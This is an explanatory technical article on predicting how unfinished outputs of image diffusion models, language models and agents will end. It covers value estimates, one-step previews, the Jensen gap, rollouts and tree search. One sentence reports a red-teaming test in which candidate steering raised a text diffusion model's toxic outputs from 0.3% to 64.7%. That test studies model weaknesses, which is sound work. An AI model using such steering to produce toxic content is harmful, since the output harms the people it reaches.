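# Judging unfinished AI outputs by predicting how they will end

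## What a forecast of an unfinished output can say

Generative AI systems build their outputs in steps. An image model gradually removes noise from a picture, a language model writes text one word fragment at a time, and an agent (a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line) alternates between acting and observing the results. Before the last step, the output is only partial, such as a noisy image, the opening of a text, or an agent's first few actions. The whole sequence from the start to the finished output is called a trajectory.

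Engineers often judge unfinished outputs, mostly by forecasting how they would turn out if finished. They use the forecast to decide whether to stop the run, hand it to a better model or put more computation into it. Whether such forecasts deserve trust depends first on what is being predicted, which is less obvious than it looks.

### How images, texts and agent runs come about

Diffusion models, a leading family of image generators, start from pure random noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In each round, a neural network estimates the noise in the current image. Subtracting that estimate gives a guess at the clean image, known as the clean estimate. The sampler then moves part of the way towards the clean estimate, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. The original method typically needs 1,000 rounds, though newer samplers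 need far fewer. Early rounds settle the overall structure and later ones fill in the detail. The clean estimate is an average over all finished images consistent with the noisy one, so it is blurry when there is a lot of noise.

A language model writes from left to right. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far, a decoding rule picks one, and the process repeats until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a tree, with the prompt as the root, each partial text as a branching point and the finished texts as the leaves. Unlike a diffusion sampler, which can change any pixel until the last round, a language model writing this way cannot change a token it has already written. It can correct an error only by adding text later, so the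 error stays in the output.

Agents also interact with the world outside the model. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) breaks each turn of a coding agent into a thought, an action and an observation. The model writes down what it intends, opens a file or runs a test, and receives whatever the computer returns. The last action submits a patch, a set of changes to the code, and the project's automatic tests give it a 1 or a 0. The observations carry information that nobody had at the start. For example, one bug report may need only a typo fixed while a similar one needs a rewrite across several modules, and a few turns of exploring the code may reveal which fix is needed.

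### Reasons for judging midway

The usual reason to forecast how a run will end is to save money. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed from the Start* that an agent that has misunderstood its task or begun to loop can go on using thousands of tokens before it times out. Stopping it frees the money for another attempt, and *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a controller that abandons runs that are unlikely to succeed and starts again. Son and colleagues instead let a cheap model explore for a few turns, then use a predictor to decide whether it should continue or an expensive model should take over.

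Search procedures also need midway judgements to concentrate effort on the partial solutions that look most promising. Beam search, for instance, grows several partial solutions side by side, scores them and keeps only the best few. But as Hariri and colleagues point out, once the search has discarded every branch leading to the correct answer, no later computation can recover it.

Forecasts can also help in training, because a single verdict on a forty-step solution does not show which steps led to it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success. Image researchers have begun to give feedback on single denoising rounds in a similar way.

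When an agent has access to real accounts and servers, judging its run after it finishes may be too late, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A forecast that becomes reliable only at the last step can't help prevent an irreversible action at an earlier one.

### Value is an average over endings

A reward is a number that a test, a person or a trained judge gives to a finished output. The continuation policy is whatever will finish the partial output: a particular model with its settings, or a whole procedure. A rollout is one completion, sampled to see how things end. The value of a partial output s is then the average reward over all the endings that the continuation policy would produce from it:

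V(s) = E[reward of the finished output | partial output s]

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, value is the probability of success, which is how Hariri and colleagues define the worth of a partial text. In the literature on images, *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) describes a related quantity, the soft value function, as a way of looking ahead from a noisy state to the final reward. It replaces the plain average with α log E[exp(reward/α)], which gives extra weight to good endings. If rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely, the plain value is 0.5, while the soft value is about 0.62 at α = 1 and 0.93 at α = 0.1. Here, "value" without "soft" means the plain average.

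Value cannot be observed directly, so it is usually estimated by sampling N continuations, counting the K that succeed and taking K/N. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns against treating that ratio as the true probability, since another round of sampling could give a different count. The sample sizes in use are small enough for this to matter. If the true value is 0.5, eight rollouts produce exactly four successes only about 27% of the time. Images pose a further difficulty because their reward functions are usually designed for clean pictures. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that these functions cannot be applied directly to noisy states.

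The value of a partial output also depends on who finishes it. Suppose a half-written proof still needs two lemmas. A weak model proves each with probability 0.45 and a strong model with probability 0.95, and success on one lemma does not affect the other. The proof's value is then 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.2, if the weak model finishes it, and 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9, if the strong model does. If each model proves one lemma, the value is about 0.43. We therefore can't say how good the half-written proof is without specifying who will finish it. The value also depends on the budget, since a run that would pass its tests at step 60 is worth nothing under a limit of 50 steps.

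This dependence can make scores misleading. Setlur and colleagues consider a step that merely restates the question. A very capable model solves the problem as easily after this step as after a useful one, so both steps score equally high. A very weak model fails after either step, so its scores don't distinguish them either. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, find the same dependence in training data: a scoring model trained on rollouts learns the potential of the model that completed them. They correct for this by dividing the success rate after a step by that model's success rate on the whole question, capped at 1. A rate of 0.2 from a model that solves the question only a quarter of the time thus becomes 0.8. This rough adjustment makes scores from weak and strong models somewhat more comparable.

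One also cannot infer from a leaderboard how well a model will finish a partial output. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) took questions that models could solve, interrupted each model's reasoning with the opening of its own reasoning on an unrelated question, and let it continue. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average on mathematics benchmarks of the 15 models in the study, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. The far smaller Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% on the benchmarks and recovered 98.4% of the time. The distraction is artificial and the models date from 2025, so the exact figures should not be applied to current systems. But the results show that solving problems alone and resuming a disturbed line of thought are separate skills. Similarly, Son and colleagues have the strong model restart from the original task because the weak model's reasoning can lead it into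 the same mistakes. The 0.9 in the proof example should therefore be measured by giving the strong model the actual half-written page.

A few partial outputs will fail no matter how they are continued. If a task forbids the letter "e" and the text already contains one, every ending fails. Hariri and colleagues call a test "sound for rejection" when failing it guarantees that all possible endings fail, and only such tests make it safe to discard a partial solution. Learned scores generally don't provide this guarantee.

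### Exact forecasts do not drift

Suppose a forecaster knew the true value at every step. Its forecasts would jump about as the run went on, but nobody could predict the direction of the next jump:

V(now) = E[V(one step later) | everything known now]

This is because every possible ending follows from one of the possible next steps. Averaging over the endings that follow each step, and then over the steps, gives the same number as averaging over all endings at once. In the proof example, the weak model's value starts at about 0.2. With probability 0.45 it proves the first lemma and the value rises to 0.45; with probability 0.55 it fails and the value drops to 0. The average of those two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.45 × 0.45, which is the starting value of about 0.2. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

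So if forecasts of 0.6 at step five reliably fall to 0.4 by step ten, the forecaster should have given 0.4 at step five. This reasoning applies only if the continuation policy stays the same, because handing the proof to the strong model immediately raises the value. It also applies only across all runs, not within a group selected by outcome, because exact forecasts always rise to 1 among runs that succeed.

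He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the property to test how language models reason. A second model rated how strongly a system believed an answer at the start and end of its reasoning, on questions about future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. The researchers then regressed the change in belief on the initial belief, which should give a slope of zero for a rational reasoner. They found widespread positive slopes, meaning that systems that leaned towards yes tended to end up more firmly at yes. Where the right answers were known, steeper slopes went with lower accuracy. Belief ratings are noisy, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) cautions that the noise biases such tests. But independent noise in the first rating would push the slope below zero, so it is a poor explanation for the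 positive slopes. The more serious limit is that the study measured beliefs about questions, and a system's forecasts of its own success might behave differently.

A forecaster can also avoid drift without being useful. If 30% of runs succeed, it can output 30% for every run until the last moment. Watching a run is worthwhile because good forecasts come to differ between runs. After the first lemma, an operator can tell the proofs forecast at 0.45 from those at 0 and treat them differently. Son and colleagues prove a general version of this for the choice between two models. An ideal decision-maker who has seen the partial run does at least as well on average as one who has seen only the task, ignoring the resources used to look at the run.

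### Measuring how good a forecaster is

Two kinds of trained scorer are common in this field. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from verdicts on finished outputs and scores a complete answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides PRMs by what their training labels mean. Some labels mark whether a step is correct, while others estimate how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer. The two can disagree because a logically valid step may make no progress toward the correct answer.

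Researchers usually report how well a score ranks cases by AUC, the chance that it rates a random failing case as riskier than a random succeeding one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A forecast is calibrated if its percentages match real frequencies, so that about 70% of the runs given a 70% chance of success do succeed. A forecast can rank well without being calibrated, and the reverse. If half of all runs fail, a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. A forecaster that gives a 90% chance of success to every run that succeeds and 80% to every run that fails has an AUC of 1.0 but is badly calibrated. Hariri and colleagues argue that ranking often matters more than calibration for a search that discards the weaker of two partial solutions. A rule such as "stop below 10%" needs calibrated forecasts. Some runs give no useful sign of how they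 will end until late, and *Divergent Paths* (2026) argues that a predictor must be able to abstain on those.

Operators worry most about the false stop, which ends a run that would have succeeded. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of agents' awareness of their budgets, calls it a false abort, and Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call it a false kill in *StopLoss*. The false-stop rate is usually measured as the share of runs that would have succeeded but were stopped. At a rate of 5%, a system with 700 potential successes loses 35 of them. Repeated checks can stop more good runs. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, two checks each let 98% of the good runs through. Together they pass 98% if both reject the same runs, but only 96% if they reject different ones.

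### The competing positions

Value can't be measured directly, so practitioners disagree about what to use instead. Some score a preview, such as an image model's one-step guess at its finished picture. Others use rollouts, completing the output several times and averaging the verdicts, which *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) describes as computationally demanding for images. Training a model on past trajectories and their verdicts to predict the outcome of a new one in a single pass takes less computation. Practitioners who distrust all forecasts instead check whether each step is sound, and the most cautious let the run finish and judge only the result.

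## Judging a one-step preview of the finished output

At every step, a diffusion model estimates the clean image, and this estimate can serve as a preview of the finished image. An engineer scores the preview with a judge built for finished images and treats the result as a forecast of the final score.

Previews can be judged with existing reward models, which Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025) apply without modification in *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*. The reward can be any loss function, classifier or probability estimator that measures how well an image fits the request, so a new one can be used without a training run. The alternatives take more resources. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, note that fine-tuning the generator is resource-intensive and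 ties it to a single reward, while generating many images and keeping the best one uses a lot of computation on images that score badly.

The preview takes almost no computation beyond what the network has already done, but the judge still has to score it. In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) scored previews at every denoising step during training. With PickScore, a small model of human preferences, scoring took 2.8 seconds per training iteration, compared with 1.4 seconds for finished images alone. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, it took 114.6 seconds instead of 48.8.

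Text diffusion models offer a one-step preview of the finished text, and Singhal and colleagues score it with ordinary text classifiers. Language models that write from left to right have no such preview because their networks predict only the next token.

### Tweedie's formula

The preview comes from a result in statistics called Tweedie's formula. Suppose the noisy image x is a mixture of a finished image and noise:

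x = a·x₀ + σ·ε

Here x₀ is the finished image, ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every pixel, a is the share of the image that remains, and σ is the strength of the noise. Many recent models set a = 1 − t and σ = t, so t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a clean image).

A given x could have come from many finished images. Its probability density adds up all of them:

p(x) = ∫ p(x₀) N(x; a·x₀, σ²) dx₀

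where p(x₀) is how common the finished image is and N is the bell curve centred on a·x₀ with variance σ². Differentiating the bell curve with respect to x multiplies it by (a·x₀ − x)/σ². Dividing the whole expression by p(x) then turns the left side into ∇ log p(x), which researchers call the score: the direction in which noisy images become more probable. On the right side, Bayes' rule says that p(x₀)·N/p(x) is the probability of x₀ given x, so the integral becomes an average over finished images:

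∇ log p(x) = (a·E[x₀ | x] − x) / σ²

Solving for the average gives Tweedie's formula:

E[x₀ | x] = (x + σ²·∇ log p(x)) / a

The network can find the average of the possible images without listing them, because it is trained to minimise squared error, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the possible answers. A network trained to predict noise therefore learns to predict the average noise in x. Subtracting σ times that prediction from x and dividing the result by a gives the same preview.

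*Sequential Posterior Sampling with Diffusion Models* (2024) distinguishes two approximations in using this preview to stand in for the finished output. The learned score replaces the true score, and a single average image replaces the range of possible images. Better training reduces the first error, but the second would remain even if the network were perfect.

### Steering, selecting and training with previews

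Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), a method from 2022, uses previews to reconstruct an image from an indirect measurement such as a blurred photograph. Let y be the measurement and A the known operation, such as blurring, that produced it from the clean image. Bayes' rule splits the direction in which the sampler should move into two parts:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The diffusion model supplies the first part. Computing the second exactly would require averaging over every finished image that x might become. DPS instead blurs the preview and measures how far the result is from y. It traces this mismatch back through the network to find a small change to the noisy image that would reduce the mismatch, makes that change and continues to the next round. The same procedure can steer an image towards a higher reward if a differentiable reward replaces the mismatch. *Diffusion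 Graph Posterior Sampling for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2026) adapts the method to electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs the inside of an object from electrical measurements at its surface.

Looking at a preview adds almost no computation, but steering in this way requires differentiating through it. *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) points out that tracing the mismatch back through the network takes time and memory. In *VaLoP*, Kim (2026) timed DPS at 54.5 seconds for one large image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, against 17.8 seconds for guidance by a model trained to score noisy images directly.

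Feynman-Kac steering, the method of Singhal and colleagues, needs no gradient, so it also works with rewards that can't be differentiated. It runs several candidate images side by side. At chosen rounds it scores each candidate's preview, converts the scores into weights and draws a new set from the current candidates in proportion to those weights, so good candidates tend to be copied and poor ones tend to disappear. Suppose four candidates have preview scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2, and each weight is the exponential of the score. The best candidate then has a 61% chance of filling each of the four places, and each candidate with a score of 0 has a 71% chance of being dropped.

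The method has some protection against bad previews. Singhal and colleagues require the weights along each path to multiply to exp(λ·r), where r is the reward of the finished image and λ sets how strongly the reward counts. One way to do this is to base each weight on the change in the preview's score since the last check. The changes add up to the final reward because the last preview is the finished image. With a very large number of candidates, misleading early scores would then waste computation without distorting the final result. But if there are only four candidates, the method may discard the one good image before its preview looks good.

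Even so, small numbers of candidates helped. With three, a model of 0.8 billion parameters followed prompts better than a fine-tuned model of 2.6 billion, while using less computation. In a test for red-teaming (deliberately provoking bad behaviour to study it), using eight candidates raised a text diffusion model's share of toxic outputs from 0.3% to 64.7%. The preview scores must have carried information about the finished outputs, because selecting on them could not otherwise have had this effect.

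Goyal and colleagues combined selection with gradients. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an aesthetic reward, selecting among 40 candidates raised the reward to 1.19 times that of the unguided model and took about 180 times as long. Using four candidates with gradient steps raised it to 1.60 times and took about 37 times as long. The combined method also moved the images further from what the unguided model normally produces. On a measure of that distance, set to 1 for the unguided model, it scored 3.24, compared with 1.92 for selection alone.

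Savani and colleagues use previews for training. They start from Flow-GRPO, which generates a group of images for one prompt, compares each image's final reward with the group's average, and gives every denoising step in an image the same credit. A step that got an object's colour wrong can therefore be rewarded if later steps corrected it. Their variant, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, credits each step with the change it makes to the preview's score. These changes add up to the final reward minus the first preview's score. Since all images in a group start from the same noise, the images with the highest final rewards still get the highest totals.

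The resulting model, trained with PickScore and sampled at the usual guidance strength, scored 0.71 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Flow-GRPO scored 0.68. Both scored 0.60 at a lower guidance strength, so the clearer benefit was speed. The stepwise method needed enough fewer training iterations to finish sooner, even though each one took longer. These results are only partly evidence for one-step previews, because the method takes five denoising steps to produce each preview. The researchers chose five because they found estimates from one to three steps noisy, though their appendix reports similar training results with two, five and eight steps.

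### When no ending looks like the average

Suppose a finished output x is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the current noisy value doesn't indicate which. The preview shows the average, 0, which never occurs as a finished output. If the reward is x², both endings earn 1, so the average reward is 1, but the preview earns 0. This difference between the reward of the average ending and the average reward of the endings is the Jensen gap.

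Pictures can fail in the same way. Suppose a prompt specifies exactly one car, and the car will appear on the left in half of the endings and on the right in the other half. The average image contains two faint cars. A judge that counts objects may find two cars or none, although every ending would satisfy the prompt.

The gap closes as the noise falls. For the number that ends at +1 or −1, Tweedie's formula gives a preview of tanh(a·x/σ²). The following values assume that x lies exactly where an ending of +1 would put it if the random noise happened to be zero:

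| Noise level t | Preview | Reward of the preview | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

For a smooth reward, a short calculation shows what controls the size of the gap. Write m for the average ending, and expand the reward around m. The linear term averages to zero, because deviations above and below the mean cancel. The first term that survives is the quadratic one:

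E[r(x₀)] ≈ r(m) + ½·tr(H·C)

H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the reward curves around m in each direction. C, the covariance of the endings, describes how widely they spread and in which directions. The trace, tr, adds up the products. In the example, H is 2 and C is 1, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, exactly the missing amount.

The gap is therefore small if the endings are nearly alike, if the reward is close to a straight line over the range they cover, or if they differ only in ways that don't affect the score. For example, a preview with an undecided background may be adequate for a judge that scores only the face. The reward's curvature determines whether the preview scores too high or too low. With the reward −x² and endings of +1 and −1, the preview scores 0 while both endings score −1, so the preview is too optimistic. DPS has this problem when it compares a preview with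 a measurement. If the measurement is 0 and the endings are again +1 and −1, the preview fits the measurement exactly even though neither ending does. In general, the average squared mismatch of the endings exceeds the squared mismatch of their average by tr(A·C·Aᵀ).

The network contains the information needed to estimate C. Kim gives a second version of Tweedie's formula, in which the covariance equals t²/(1 − t) times the sensitivity of the preview to small changes in the noisy image. In the example at t = 0.5 and x = 0, the sensitivity is 2 and the factor is 0.5, which gives the correct variance of 1. A preview that changes a lot when the noisy image changes slightly therefore suggests that the finished image is still uncertain.

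The expansion breaks down for judges that only pass or fail an output. If a number passes when it exceeds 0.5 and the endings are split evenly between +1 and −1, half of the endings pass but the preview of 0 fails. The reward is flat around 0, so H is zero and the formula predicts no gap. Such tests are common, and with them a small computed correction does not show that the preview's score is accurate.

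The gap can mislead a search because it varies with how uncertain each candidate's ending is. A constant gap would do little harm, since it would leave the candidates' order unchanged. With the reward x², for example, a candidate certain to end at 0.5 has a value of 0.25 and a preview score of 0.25. The candidate that will end at +1 or −1 has a value of 1 but a preview score of 0, so selecting by preview score keeps the worse candidate.

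The same effect distorts the training signal in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO. Savani and colleagues found that preview scores changed most in the early steps and took this as a sign that decisions about composition drive most of the improvement. That may well be right, but scores would also change most in the early steps if the previews were only becoming less blurred. In the table, the preview's reward rises from 0 to 1 while the value stays at 1. Previews made in five steps are less blurred than one-step previews, which should weaken the effect but may not remove it.

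### Average reward and soft value

A preview can also go wrong because it estimates the wrong quantity. Samplers that steer towards high rewards usually aim to produce each finished image with a probability proportional to p(x₀)·exp(λ·r(x₀)). To do that exactly, they must weight a noisy image by exp(λ·V), where V is its soft value:

V = (1/λ)·log E[exp(λ·r(x₀)) | x]

This is the soft value described earlier, with λ in place of 1/α. For small λ, it is approximately the average reward plus λ/2 times the variance of the reward. The soft value is therefore higher for noisy images whose endings vary more in reward, since sampling can pick out the good ones.

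If the endings are again +1 and −1 but the reward is the number itself, the reward is linear, so there is no Jensen gap. The average reward and the preview's score are both 0. The soft value is 0.43 at λ = 1 and 0.86 at λ = 5. The small-λ approximation gives 0.5 at λ = 1, which is reasonably close, and 2.5 at λ = 5, which is more than the maximum reward of 1.

As *Diffusion Tree Sampling* explains, most methods that steer without training replace the soft value with the average reward, and then replace the average reward with the reward of the preview. The first substitution can only lower the estimate, while the second can raise or lower it. Kim follows the common practice of guiding by the average reward and tuning the guidance strength by hand. For a decision such as whether to stop a run, the average reward is the natural quantity, because the operator will get only one ending and cannot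 choose which.

### Errors at different noise levels

*Diffusion Tree Sampling* measured the error of one-step previews on a toy diffusion model with 100 noise levels, trained on points from a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. The previews landed close to the true data points at low noise but became essentially random towards the highest noise levels.

That result reflects both how wrong the preview is and how uncertain the ending still is. At full noise, x contains no information about the ending, so even a perfect average must miss the actual data point by a wide margin. A second test in the same work separates these two effects better. The researchers completed noisy states 1,000 times to obtain a reference for the soft value, and compared it with the reward of the preview. The preview's estimates had high bias (error in a consistent direction) and high variance, and both generally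 grew with the noise. So the estimates were bad forecasts of the value itself, at least in two dimensions.

Kim found a similar pattern at a realistic scale. He took states from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at four noise levels, nudged each in the direction recommended by DPS, and measured how much a human preference score rose in the completed images. Nudges at high noise raised the score less than half as much as nudges at low noise. He attributes this gap to the preview's gradient missing the part of the reward that is nonlinear over the possible endings, which can be large when those endings fall into several distinct groups. The gradient is exact at every noise level for a linear reward.

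Unfortunately, the noisiest rounds are also the ones that settle the overall structure. Savani and colleagues show why with a formula for the ratio of signal to noise at spatial frequency k, where low frequencies carry layout and high frequencies carry texture:

SNR = ((1 − t)/t)² / |k|^α

The first factor is about 0.01 at t = 0.9, 1 at t = 0.5 and 81 at t = 0.1. The second factor reflects that natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies (α is a positive constant). A judge of composition can therefore rely on previews earlier than a judge of fine detail.

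Preview scores can also be misleading for individual runs. Savani and colleagues plot the scores for two images made from the same prompt. One dips at t = 0.86 and the other drops sharply at t = 0.71, yet both recover and finish with nearly the same reward, about 0.90. An operator who discarded the images at their low points would have lost two good ones. Savani and colleagues chose the pair as an illustration, so it does not show how often scores drop and recover like this.

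### The pull towards common features

The preview is an average of the possible finished images, so it gives the most weight to common features. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work by Um and colleagues showing that the clean estimate leans towards majority features of the training data. If 95% of the images consistent with a noisy state show an ordinary frog and 5% show a hairy one, the ordinary frog gets 95% of the weight, and the preview shows at most a trace of hair.

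This is correct as an average, but it causes a problem when the user asked for the hairy frog. The judge scores a picture with almost no hair and may give it no credit for the 5% chance. A search for rare results depends on telling apart candidates with chances of 5% and 1%, since the first is five times as likely to succeed, but the judge could score both equally low.

Lee and colleagues try to correct the drift in the generator itself. They blend guidance for the rare prompt with guidance for a related common one, using Tweedie's formula at each step to compute the mixture that keeps the clean estimate closest to that of the rare prompt. On RareBench, a set of prompts for unusual concepts, this raised Stable Diffusion 3's average score from 61.5 to 84.1, compared with 75.7 for an earlier method that alternated between rare and common prompts on a fixed schedule. The improvement shows that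 models drift away from rare concepts and that step-by-step correction helps, but not how much of the drift comes from averaging, since models have also seen few examples of such concepts and may have learned them poorly.

### Repairs

VaLoP, Kim's method, looks ahead only part of the way. From a noisy image at level t, it takes one step towards the preview and stops at a less noisy level s:

x_s = (s/t)·x + (1 − s/t)·preview

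There it applies a value model, a network trained to predict rewards from noisy images. It then computes how changing the original noisy image would alter the score at level s, and uses the result to steer. Setting s = 0 jumps all the way to the preview and gives DPS, while setting s = t removes the lookahead and leaves only the value model. In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, results were best with s between 0.6t and 0.8t and worsened towards both ends, which supports the diagnosis that a full jump averages over too much.

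With a score of human preference as the reward, the unguided model averaged 0.286, DPS 0.361, guidance by the value model alone 0.366 and VaLoP 0.382. VaLoP also scored higher on the target reward than DPS and the value model alone for all nine combinations of three image models and three rewards. Because the guided methods were optimizing the same score used to compare them, the independent GenEval results matter more. The unguided model scored 0.694 on GenEval, DPS 0.711, the value model alone 0.647 and VaLoP 0.726. With an aesthetic reward, however, all three guided versions fell below the unguided model on GenEval, VaLoP to 0.672, since a better estimate of the reward does not help with qualities the reward leaves out.

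Plain previews can still be useful. Despite its errors at high noise, DPS achieved most of VaLoP's gain in human preference. Kim found a similar pattern on a set of simulated robot tasks, where a diffusion-style model generates short sequences of movements and a trained critic scores them. Steering by one-step previews raised the success rate from 61.4% to 65.3%, and VaLoP reached 66.3%.

VaLoP loses the main advantage of previews, which is that a new judge works immediately, because for images it needs a value model for each reward. It is also slow, taking 30.4 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A faster version takes 15.4 seconds by training a small extra network to approximate the most compute-intensive calculation. That network needs training only once per image generator and works for other rewards, but each reward still needs its own value model.

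Other fixes from 2026 keep the ordinary judge but change its input. Diamond Maps, one of the methods Kim reviews, trains a network that can jump from a noisy image to a random finished one. Each jump produces one possible ending rather than a blend of several, so averaging the exponentiated rewards over many jumps estimates the soft value without a Jensen gap. The network has to be trained for each generator but not for each reward, and every additional ending requires another jump and another call to the judge.

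## Completing the output several times and judging the results

The most direct way around a blurred preview is to let the model finish the output, score the result, and do the same again several times from the same partial output. The average score of these rollouts estimates the value:

V̂(s) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

Here K is the number of rollouts, and r₁ to r_K are the rewards of the finished outputs. The estimate is unbiased even when K is 1, meaning its errors average to zero over many repetitions. This is true only if the rollouts come from the continuation policy that will finish the output, with the same settings and budget.

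This method has no Jensen gap because the judge scores each completed output separately, before the scores are averaged. In the earlier example of a car that may end up on the left or the right, each completed output contains one solid car for the judge to count.

### The number of rollouts a judgement needs

Suppose each finished output either succeeds or fails, and the true chance of success is p. If we estimate p as the fraction of K rollouts that succeed, the standard error, roughly the estimate's typical distance from p, is √(p(1 − p)/K). With eight rollouts and p = 0.5, it is about 0.18, so three or five successes would be quite ordinary. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

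Comparing two partial outputs is harder because both estimates are noisy. If the outputs' true values are 0.5 and 0.6 and each gets K rollouts, the standard error of the difference is √((0.25 + 0.24)/K), or 0.7/√K. For the gap of 0.1 to equal two standard errors, each output needs 196 rollouts. With only eight each, the better output has the higher estimate just 56% of the time. The estimates tie 18% of the time, and the worse output has the higher estimate the rest of the time.

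Judging every step of a solution takes many tokens, even with a few rollouts per step. If a solution has ten steps of 100 tokens each, nine rollouts from the start of every step generate about 49,500 tokens, roughly fifty times the length of the solution.

### Rewinding a language model

It is easy to return a language model to an earlier point in its output. The model's state at that point is just the prompt and the text so far, so feeding these back in restores it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) used this to train models on mathematics.

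They started from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes a model more likely to repeat steps that turned out better than expected. To set the expectation, it trains a second network, called the value network, to predict the final reward from a partial solution. VinePPO uses rollouts instead. It splits each solution into steps, samples nine completions from each point between steps, and credits each step with the change in estimated value:

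credit for a step = V̂(after the step) − V̂(before the step)

In one problem from the study, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the model had to find g(4). It needed the x for which f(x) is 4, but it started calculating f(4) instead. The estimated value fell by 0.6 at that step and never recovered. In another solution, two routine steps in adding fractions changed the estimate by −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contained an error or an insight. The standard error of the difference between two nine-rollout estimates can reach 0.24, so chance may explain much of those two changes.

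The researchers also compared how well PPO's value network and VinePPO's rollouts judged partial solutions. They ran 256 rollouts from each step of solutions by DeepSeekMath 7B to get reference values with a standard error of at most about 0.03. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether each method gave its highest score to the step with the highest reference value. The value network's accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from guessing for most of training, while VinePPO's rollouts picked the best step with high accuracy throughout.

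The value networks had seemed accurate by a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in the values they were predicting. But a network can score this well by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two continuations of the same solution. The networks' errors also grew as solutions went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect this is because the openings of solutions resemble the training data, so the networks can rely on memory there but not later. The rollouts' errors shrank as solutions went on, because a longer text leaves less uncertainty about how it will end.

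Another test counted how often each method came within 0.05 of the reference. The value network improved to 65% during training, while rollouts scored between 70% and 90%. The rollouts' score depends heavily on the kind of steps in the test. When the reference is 0.5, the closest estimates nine rollouts can give are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both off by more than 0.05. So most of the successes must have come from steps with values close to 0 or 1, where nearly all rollouts end the same way.

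VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy of six training methods on both competition problems and grade-school problems, with both models in the study. Each training step took longer than PPO's, at 583 seconds instead of 312 for the larger model and 380 instead of 80 for the smaller, which has 1.1 billion parameters. But VinePPO needed fewer steps, so on the competition problems it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model and one-third with the smaller.

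Nine rollouts are far too few to reliably distinguish a value of 0.5 from 0.6, but they were enough for training because unbiased errors tend to cancel over many thousands of steps. An operator deciding whether to stop a single run can't rely on that averaging. On the smaller model, increasing the number of rollouts from one to three to nine improved accuracy and shortened total training time. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the poor ranking is a reason for caution about value networks trained alongside a model in this way, and other kinds of learned predictors may do better.

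### Growing a tree of images

Completing a noisy image takes many more denoising rounds, and most methods throw the result away once they have scored it. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* keeps every rollout in a tree, where branching points are noisy images and leaves are finished ones. It repeats four phases:

1. Selection: starting from the root, the algorithm moves from branch to branch, choosing each with a probability proportional to exp(λ·V̂), where V̂ is the branch's current estimated soft value. It stops at a finished image or at a noisy image that has room for another branch. Images that it has visited more often may have more branches.
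2. Expansion: it adds a branch by taking one random denoising step from that noisy image.
3. Rollout: it denoises the new image to the end and adds the whole path to the tree.
4. Backup: it scores the finished image and works back to the root, updating the estimated value of every noisy image on the path.

The backup combines the values of a noisy image's branches using the soft average:

V̂(parent) = (1/λ)·log(average of exp(λ·V̂(branch)))

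With λ = 1 and two branches valued at 0 and 1, the parent's value is 0.62. If a third branch later turns out to be worth 1, the parent's value rises to 0.76. Information from finished images thus improves choices at high noise levels, where one-step previews are least reliable. As the number of rollouts grows, the distribution of sampled images converges to the intended reward-weighted distribution.

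Collecting many rollouts matters more for the soft value than for the plain average, because the soft value is the logarithm of an average and estimates of it from a few rollouts tend to be too low. In the earlier example, equally likely rewards of +1 and −1 had a soft value of 0.43 at λ = 1. The estimate averages 0 with one rollout, 0.22 with two and 0.39 with eight. In the two-dimensional tests described earlier, single rollouts and one-step previews had high bias and variance, and the tree reduced both bias and variance.

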